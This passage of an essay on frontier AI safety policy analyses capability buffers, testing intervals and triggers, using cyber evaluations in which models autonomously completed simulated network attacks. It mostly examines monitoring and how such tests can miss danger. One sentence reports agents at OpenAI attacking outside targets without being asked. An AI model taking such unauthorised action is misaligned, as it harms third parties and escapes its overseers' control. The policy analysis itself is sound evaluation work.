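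AISI said the models might have done better with larger budgets, better agent software or a person guiding them, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The setup error is a good reason not to treat the result as a success rate against real companies, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between the models if Sol started with the same advantage.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, so its true success rate is at least 76 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If Sol made twelve attempts, its rate could have been as high as 22 percent. On the curve for the 50-step task, going from 22 to 76 percent takes about 31 times the effective compute, or 19 months of progress at 9x a year. OpenAI released the two models eight weeks apart, so at that pace the curve would have to be steeper to produce this gap.

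At 9x a year, effective compute grows only 1.4-fold in eight weeks, and a logistic curve would need a slope of about 16 to match the observed rise. At twice that pace of progress, compute doubles and the slope is about 8. Both are steeper than 7.3, the slope at which the rise from 10 to 90 percent fits inside one 4x interval. The other possibility is that the models were much further apart in effective compute than their release dates suggest. This is plausible because OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since February 2026. Either way, a developer that used success on Zero Energy itself as its trigger would have had no warning from testing Sol.

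AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI had been revising its forecasts of cyber progress upwards throughout the year. The failed forecast came from one of the most experienced groups in the field and concerned the kind of task a cyber buffer is meant to cover.

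### Signs of the rise in easier tests

The rise was visible in tests that gave partial credit or contained easier tasks. The security company Irregular tested the same two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on several sets of cyber challenges. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

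| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Sol was already succeeding at more than a quarter of the full attack scenarios, so a developer with a 20 percent trigger on CyScenarioBench would have acted on Sol, before GPT-6 Astra was finished. But that number is easy to choose in hindsight, and the same trigger would have fired on a model that never solved Zero Energy.

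These scores also make the Zero Energy result look less isolated. The odds of success rose about fourfold on CyScenarioBench and about tenfold on the easy FrontierCyber challenges. On Zero Energy, the limits of 22 and 76 percent imply a rise of at least elevenfold. The true rise could be far larger, but the data are compatible with a strong general improvement that also enabled the models to complete one difficult, all-or-nothing task.

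Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels evidently did not rank the tasks by how hard they were for Sol. A developer that sets its trigger on "easy" tasks to get an early warning should first check that weaker models solve them more often than "hard" ones. The zeros on the elite challenges are weak evidence of how far away success is, as Zero Energy demonstrated.

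AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, showed partial progress in more detail. It simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have recorded no successes before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

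Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged just under 18 steps, not much above Opus 4.6's average. Much of the improvement in the average came from the runs that finished. We would expect this pattern if a few hard steps in the middle stopped most attempts and the later steps were easier for any model that got past them, but only the results for each step could confirm this.

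A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve a second range, which simulates an industrial control system (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). Successes on the first range doubled from three to six, but with only ten attempts per version, chance could explain the difference. Two versions that both succeed about half the time would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The success on the second range is better evidence that the later version had improved.

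Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't rise further, but the model can still get cheaper and faster. GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra's perfect score at 61 percent lower cost and in 64 percent less time, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make two and a half times as many attempts.

### Hacktron's comparisons

The security company Hacktron saw a similar change between two Claude models in July 2026, while looking for flaws in OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's bug bounty program. Claude Opus 4.8 "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit", the team said in TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which produced one within hours. The team reported the flaws, and the companies fixed them.

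Opus 4.8 had helped build an exploit that worked with some protections disabled, but not one that worked reliably on the real configuration, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători în securitate au demonstrat, folosind Claude, cum pot ajunge la codul*. A trigger could be based on this kind of early, partial success. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 5 scores 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, a gain equivalent to 3.3 months of progress in just under two months, and the two models' error ranges overlap. So a change from failure to success on one important task was compatible with a fairly modest overall gain.

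The comparison is weaker than AISI's because it involved one target and no fixed number of attempts. By the time Opus 5 came out, the researchers knew more about the problem and had Opus 4.8's partial solution. They ran Opus 5 as an agent in a loop against a local copy of the target. If they had not done the same with Opus 4.8, some of the difference comes from the setup.

By contrast, Hacktron's tests on the Chrome browser show that progress almost exactly on trend can feel like a leap to an expert user. In its first test, Claude Opus 4.6 took a week to write an exploit for an old version of Chrome, at a cost of $2,283 and with about 20 hours of human help. Three months later, Sol Ultra, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote one for a recent version with only limited help. Pedhapati called this "a huge jump" in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. Opus 4.6 was released five months before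 Sol, and the two models are 6.1 points apart on the index, which is 5.2 months of progress at the trend rate.

Here the hours of human help are a better measure than success or failure, since both models eventually succeeded. A drop from 20 hours to a few nudges can be decisive for an attacker who lacks the expertise to provide that help, but may matter little to one who has it.

### Why the public record is an imperfect check

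OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of these models, so only OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6 Astra had 1.4, 4 or 40 times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had 40 times as much, the Zero Energy results are compatible with a fairly gradual rise in success as compute grows, and OpenAI should have tested intermediate versions. If it had 1.4 times as much, a 4x interval between evaluations would be far too long for this task.

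The developer also has checkpoints that outsiders never see. A change that looks instantaneous between two releases may have happened over several weeks of training, during which the developer could have tested the model. Public comparisons can therefore exaggerate how suddenly the ability appeared to the developer. Outsiders can't tell from these comparisons whether the developer did test the model during those weeks.

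Token limits can also create or hide a jump. In its work on test-time compute, AISI found that raising the limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Its February estimate of cyber time horizons allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the lower limit, the new models would probably have failed the range as Sol did, and AISI would have recorded no change.

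People are also more likely to hear about dramatic leaps than ordinary results. Suppose evaluators run 60 tests on each new model, and each test has a 2 percent chance of showing a dramatic leap even when the model has improved at the usual pace. The chance of at least one leap is about 70 percent, and that test will get the headlines. Hacktron also published a less exciting result under the title "Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)", listed in its *Security research & insights*. On its own benchmark for finding flaws, smaller models run repeatedly could do better for the money than larger frontier models.

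This selection makes leaps look more common than they are, so Zero Energy should not be treated as a typical test. But even uncommon leaps matter for the buffer, which has to hold for every dangerous ability the developer is responsible for. If a developer tracks 20 dangerous tasks and the model leaps past the buffer on one, staying within it on the other 19 doesn't make the model safe.

Models also keep improving while evaluators build and run tests. A round of METR's time-horizon tests takes at least one to two weeks, during which effective compute grows by less than 10 percent at 9x a year. That fits within Anthropic's original allowance of 1.5x. Building Zero Energy took five months, enough for 2.5-fold growth at the same rate and 6.2-fold growth if progress is twice as fast. At the faster rate, a developer that starts work on a harder test only after its models have solved the old one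 could use up a sixfold buffer before the new test is ready.

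## Choosing the buffer, the interval and the response

Anthropic and Google, the two developers that once published a sixfold capability buffer, have both dropped the number. They still have to decide how often to test, which result should trigger a response, and what that response should be. Their current policies leave most of this to judgment.

### What replaced the sixfold buffer

Anthropic removed its buffer in October 2024, explaining in its policy's changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how far a model should stay from the danger level. Instead, testers had to match the effort they expected from real attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. Anthropic kept the 4x interval but extended the time limit from three months to six.

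Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model's passing the 4x or six-month limit. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, the staff member in charge of the policy could set the limit below a 4x increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

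In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analyzed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. These rules set deadlines for publishing analyses but do not limit how much a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

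Google still refers to a safety buffer but no longer gives its size. Its April 2026 framework sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a danger level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, Google may change the thresholds or test more often. A full assessment is due before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions that have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google also runs checks that take fewer resources after rounds of post-training.

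The April revision introduced Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk but not yet a severe one. Google has defined them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment. They can reduce the harm from overshoot, because a company that already has some safeguards at a lower level is less exposed if a model passes the higher one unnoticed.

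OpenAI also ties its tests mainly to deployments. Under its 2025 framework, it runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are results chosen in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. Experts can then investigate further, for example through laboratory studies. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, it also picks a checkpoint to test during development. OpenAI uses automated tests partly for speed. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it noted that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. Since then, it has added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

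Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit under Measure 4.1 to a safety margin that accounts for later capability gains, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set the size of that margin. Signatories also define trigger points for lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. OpenAI handles its duties under the EU's AI Act in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses legal compute thresholds. Such thresholds help determine which models the law covers, but a developer still has to decide how much growth to allow between tests.

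### Sizing a buffer step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know how often to test for the 50-step network attack described earlier. The success curve for that attack is based on an error rate per step that halves with every 4x increase in effective compute. The curve and the allowances below are invented, but a developer could use the same method with its own estimates.

**Choosing the score and the danger level.** The harm here comes from completed attacks, so the developer measures the completion rate, giving the model the tools, budget and number of attempts a realistic attacker would have. The developer sets the danger level at a completion rate of 50 percent.

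The trigger should be low enough to give warning but high enough that models far from dangerous rarely reach it. If the developer runs the attack 20 times in each round of tests, the lowest trigger it can use is one success, or 5 percent.

On this curve, going from a 5 percent success rate to the danger level of 50 percent takes about 18 times the effective compute, so a 5 percent trigger gives an 18x buffer. A 15 percent trigger, or three successes in 20 runs, gives only 7.3x. A real developer would have several curves that it can't rule out, and should use the one that gives the smallest buffer.

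**Add the allowances.** Besides growth between tests (I), growth during tests (G) and later gains from outside pretraining (E), the buffer has to cover an error in the test itself. If attackers can get more out of the same model than the testers did, the model is closer to the danger level than it appears. With M for this difference, expressed in effective compute, the developer needs

I × G × E × M ≤ B

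M is hard to estimate, but it is often greater than 1. After one round of Anthropic's tests, a member of its stress-testing team acknowledged in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been "significant under-elicitation". The commenter added that the model was far enough from the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. OpenAI likewise treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do.

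**Set the interval.** The developer divides the buffer by the allowances.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Buffer with a 5% trigger (B) | 18x |
| Growth during tests (G) | 1.5x |
| Later gains from outside pretraining (E) | 2x |
| Better elicitation by attackers (M) | 2x |
| Longest interval between tests (I) | 3x |

A 3x interval lasts six months if effective compute grows 9x a year, or three months if progress is twice as fast. With the 15 percent trigger, the same allowances leave an interval of only 1.2x. At the slower rate, that lasts about a month, which is barely long enough to run a thorough test.

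Before testing, the developer should decide and write down what it will stop if the trigger fires, who can restart it, how soon further tests must be completed, and what it will do if those tests are inconclusive.

After each round, the developer can check its estimates. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for informal forecasts of how models would perform on the same tasks at the next round. If models keep doing better than the developer forecast, its curve is too shallow or its allowances are too small, and it should shorten the interval.

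### Three ways to reduce overshoot

A developer that finds the risk of overshoot too high can widen the buffer by lowering the trigger, test more often, or make the tests more sensitive. The next table compares these options on the same 50-step attack. The starting design has a 4x interval and a trigger of three successes in 20 runs. In every design, effective compute grows 1.5x during the tests.

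| Design | Trigger | Interval | Chance of overshoot | Chance of a false alarm | Runs per 16x of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3 of 20 | 4x | 6% | 6% | 40 |
| Larger buffer | 1 of 20 | 4x | 0.1% | 48% | 40 |
| Shorter interval | 3 of 20 | 2x | 0.1% | 11% | 80 |
| More sensitive tests | 4 of 40 | 4x | 0.6% | 10% | 80 |

Overshoot here means the model passes the danger level before the developer has any result that triggers action. A false alarm means the trigger fires while the model still needs at least 12 times more effective compute to reach the danger level, which takes about 14 months if effective compute grows 9x a year. The percentages average over where the tests fall on the curve and assume runs are independent. They do not yet include gains made outside pretraining or better elicitation by attackers.

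The starting design satisfies the simple rule for a buffer, because 4 × 1.5 is less than 7.3. It still overshoots about once in 16 cases, because a model that has passed the trigger level can, by chance, succeed fewer than three times in 20 runs. A developer that sizes its buffer from the true success curve therefore needs some extra room for chance failures in the tests.

Lowering the trigger to one success almost eliminates this risk without extra testing, but it gives the developer a nearly even chance of a false alarm. Compared with the starting design, it avoids about 6 overshoots and adds about 42 false alarms per 100 cases. The change is worthwhile if an overshoot is more than seven times as harmful as a false alarm. That is likely when an overshoot could mean a stolen model that helps people make weapons, but less clear when the danger level marks a modest increase in ordinary cybercrime.

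Halving the interval reduces overshoot by the same amount with far fewer false alarms, but it doubles the number of runs and leaves less time between rounds. If growth is steady, testing then takes 58 percent of the time, twice its share with a 4x interval.

The more sensitive design uses the same total number of runs as the shorter interval, but in half as many rounds. With 40 runs per round, the developer can lower the trigger from 15 to 10 percent without many more false alarms. This design suits a test that takes a long time to set up but can run many copies at once. A developer might get the same precision with fewer runs by testing easier versions of the task, if the weaker models do find them easier.

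The ranking changes if the testers elicit the model's capabilities poorly, for example if attackers can get as much from the model as the testers would get from one with four times the effective compute.

| Design | Chance of overshoot if attackers gain 4x |
|---|---|
| Starting design | 70% |
| Larger buffer | 19% |
| Shorter interval | 46% |
| More sensitive tests | 52% |

Testing twice as often helps much less here, because the testers repeat the same mistake in every round. More runs don't correct it either. A larger buffer protects best of the three, but even an 18x buffer fails in almost a fifth of cases. A developer that suspects weak elicitation should therefore improve its prompts, tools and test budgets before adding more rounds.

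### Using a low trigger without constant pauses

A low trigger is less disruptive if it starts an investigation instead of a pause. Suppose one success in 20 runs leads to another 100 runs, and the developer acts only if at least 15 of those succeed. A model 16x below the danger level has a 70 percent chance of triggering the extra runs but less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 15 successes in them. A model 6x below the danger level reaches 15 successes about 80 percent of the time. The developer has to include the time for the extra runs in G or stop training until it has the results.

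Several policies similarly combine quick tests with more intensive ones. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with quick preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" below the hazardous ones. OpenAI's automated tests and expert investigations can also work as two stages. In both cases, the quick test may miss something and the intensive test may then never happen, so the quick test should have the lower trigger.

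A second stage of testing helps only if it can settle the question, and for biological risks it sometimes can't. Anthropic (2026) reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A developer facing this problem needs a rule for ambiguous results, because more testing may not produce a clear answer in time.

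### What happened when a trigger fired

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives an idea of how long a response takes. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI began to act before it had this confirmation, which took another 25 days.

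OpenAI had to build much of its response in those weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra that involved tools. This added to a monitoring system that it estimated would need roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Some of these measures responded to an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, so the Astra finding was not the only reason for the delays and extra computing.

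In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level, and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it still described the update as future work, while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. Those strict controls may well have been enough, but a developer that writes its response after the trigger is met has to judge, under commercial pressure, whether its improvised measures are good enough to continue.

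If training continues during the response, the buffer also has to cover the growth in effective compute over that time. Over 25 days, effective compute grows about 1.16x at 9x a year, or 1.35x if progress is twice as fast. A developer that has allowed 1.5x for testing would have little room left for building safeguards. It can either prepare the safeguards before the trigger fires or stop training when it fires.

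### When the trigger fires too early

False alarms cost money and delay useful models. They can also weaken the policy if people inside the company come to assume that a triggered test means nothing. Anthropic, for example, came to judge one of its original thresholds too low. Under its 2023 policy, signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously would have required the stronger level-3 safeguards. In October 2024, the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and speed up preparations.

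Outsiders could conclude either that the developer learned the original threshold was wrong or that it moved the threshold because a model was about to reach it. The same ambiguity arises under Google's framework, which allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided that Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the danger level. A developer can make such changes more credible by stating in advance what evidence would justify them. For example, it might raise a trigger only after independent testers have spent a fixed budget trying to show that the model is dangerous.

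How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the response it triggers. Anthropic put its level-3 safeguards in place for relevant models in May 2025 and later said that it had done so at reasonable cost. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads to safeguards like these. However, Anthropic also cites a report by the research organization RAND, according to which a security standard high enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". An alarm that calls for such security may therefore mean an indefinite pause, so developers have more reason to demand strong evidence before acting on it.

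### When frequent tests become worse tests

Anthropic lengthened its time limit from three months to six because the shorter limit forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is a serious objection to short intervals. If rushed testing caused the 4x gap in elicitation in the comparison above, the developer would be better off with the starting design and accurate tests (6 percent overshoot) than with twice as many rushed tests (46 percent overshoot).

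But six months is a long time when progress speeds up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. If progress is twice as fast as 9x a year, six months of growth exceeds the original buffer. In the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, written soon after the 2024 change, a critic thought six months was fine for the time being, but would be uncomfortable relying on a test from "within the last six months" once models were closer to being dangerous. The critic preferred testing the final model before release, but conceded that this delays deployment and gives companies a reason to rush.

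A developer could run automated tests after every 1.5x of growth and slower, more careful tests after every 3x or 4x, or sooner if the automated results change faster than forecast. The careful tests still need a firm maximum interval because the automated tests may measure the wrong thing, as any score can when a model gets past one difficult step. Some people should also work only on developing better tests, so that the next deadline doesn't take up all their time.

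### Slowing development instead

A developer can also make an interval last longer by improving its models more slowly, as Anthropic has begun to do. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and may postpone it again if security and safety work is not far enough along. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

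In a second experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, so that people have time to study it first. Amodei also set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News reports that the proposed legal waiting period is about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Amodei would require companies to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they first use it internally, rather than waiting for its public release.

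Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic's 2025 policy supports part of his criticism, because it allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment, twice as long as the offered wait. The longer period that Amodei wants for everyone would leave time for that assessment, but not for building a new test like Zero Energy, the simulated network that took five months to build. Neither wait requires the developer to stop its other research, so a waiting period limits only the growth that comes from using the new model.

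Amodei has also suggested linking the pace to results. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which a model that reaches a capability threshold can't advance or be deployed until the developer has evidence of specific safety properties. This resembles a trigger with a set response, and it likewise wouldn't work if the test missed the threshold. A fixed waiting period doesn't depend on a test detecting the danger, but the developer needs a way to use the time.

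### The case for publishing numbers

Anthropic had a sound reason for dropping the sixfold buffer, because nobody could show that six was the right number, and a precise figure can give false confidence. But without a number, outsiders have little to check. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, observes that the 2026 policy depends on flexibility and strong arguments, and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so "the central principle is trust". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's new safety goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

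The old numbers were useful even where they were wrong, because anyone could check them. Google's interval and buffer were both sixfold, for example, which left no room for growth during testing. This kind of check is impossible when a company doesn't publish how far its alert threshold is from the danger level. A number also protects the staff who run the tests, since they can point to a limit the company set before it knew how the next model would perform.

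A developer could show its uncertainty by publishing its trigger, its interval and each allowance in the inequality, with a range for each and the reason for that range. If a new training method doubled the gains from outside pretraining, the required interval would halve, and outsiders could see whether the developer had changed its schedule. Some results need secrecy, especially in biology, but a developer could usually publish the size of its margin without revealing how to build a weapon. It should announce any change to the margin before it tests the next model, since it may otherwise be changing the margin to excuse the result.

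### When no buffer can be justified

Sometimes no testing interval is short enough. In the example, the allowances for growth during tests, later gains and better elicitation multiply to 6x, before any allowance for growth between tests. If each 4x of effective compute cut the error rate per step to a quarter instead of a half, the distance from 5 to 50 percent success would shrink from 18x to about 4.2x. That is less than 6x, so even continuous testing would be too late.

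The developer could look for an easier task that gives earlier warning. If it finds none, it should put the safeguards in place before the test triggers, so that the exact moment the model becomes dangerous matters much less. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk, and said that it would then choose to install the safeguards. Its experience with biological tests shows that this was a realistic concern.

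Early safeguards don't remove the need for a buffer altogether. When Anthropic upgraded a model's safeguards under that policy, it also had to check that the model was not close to the next threshold, which required even stronger ones. Eventually a developer will reach a threshold for which it has no adequate safeguards. If it can't establish a buffer below that threshold, more frequent tests won't help, and it has to stop increasing the model's capability until it has better tests or better safeguards.

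Whether a developer would actually stop is a separate question. Anthropic said in its 2026 policy that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace. A developer that continues for this competitive reason should say so, and should not describe a buffer it has failed to establish as evidence that the next model will be safe.
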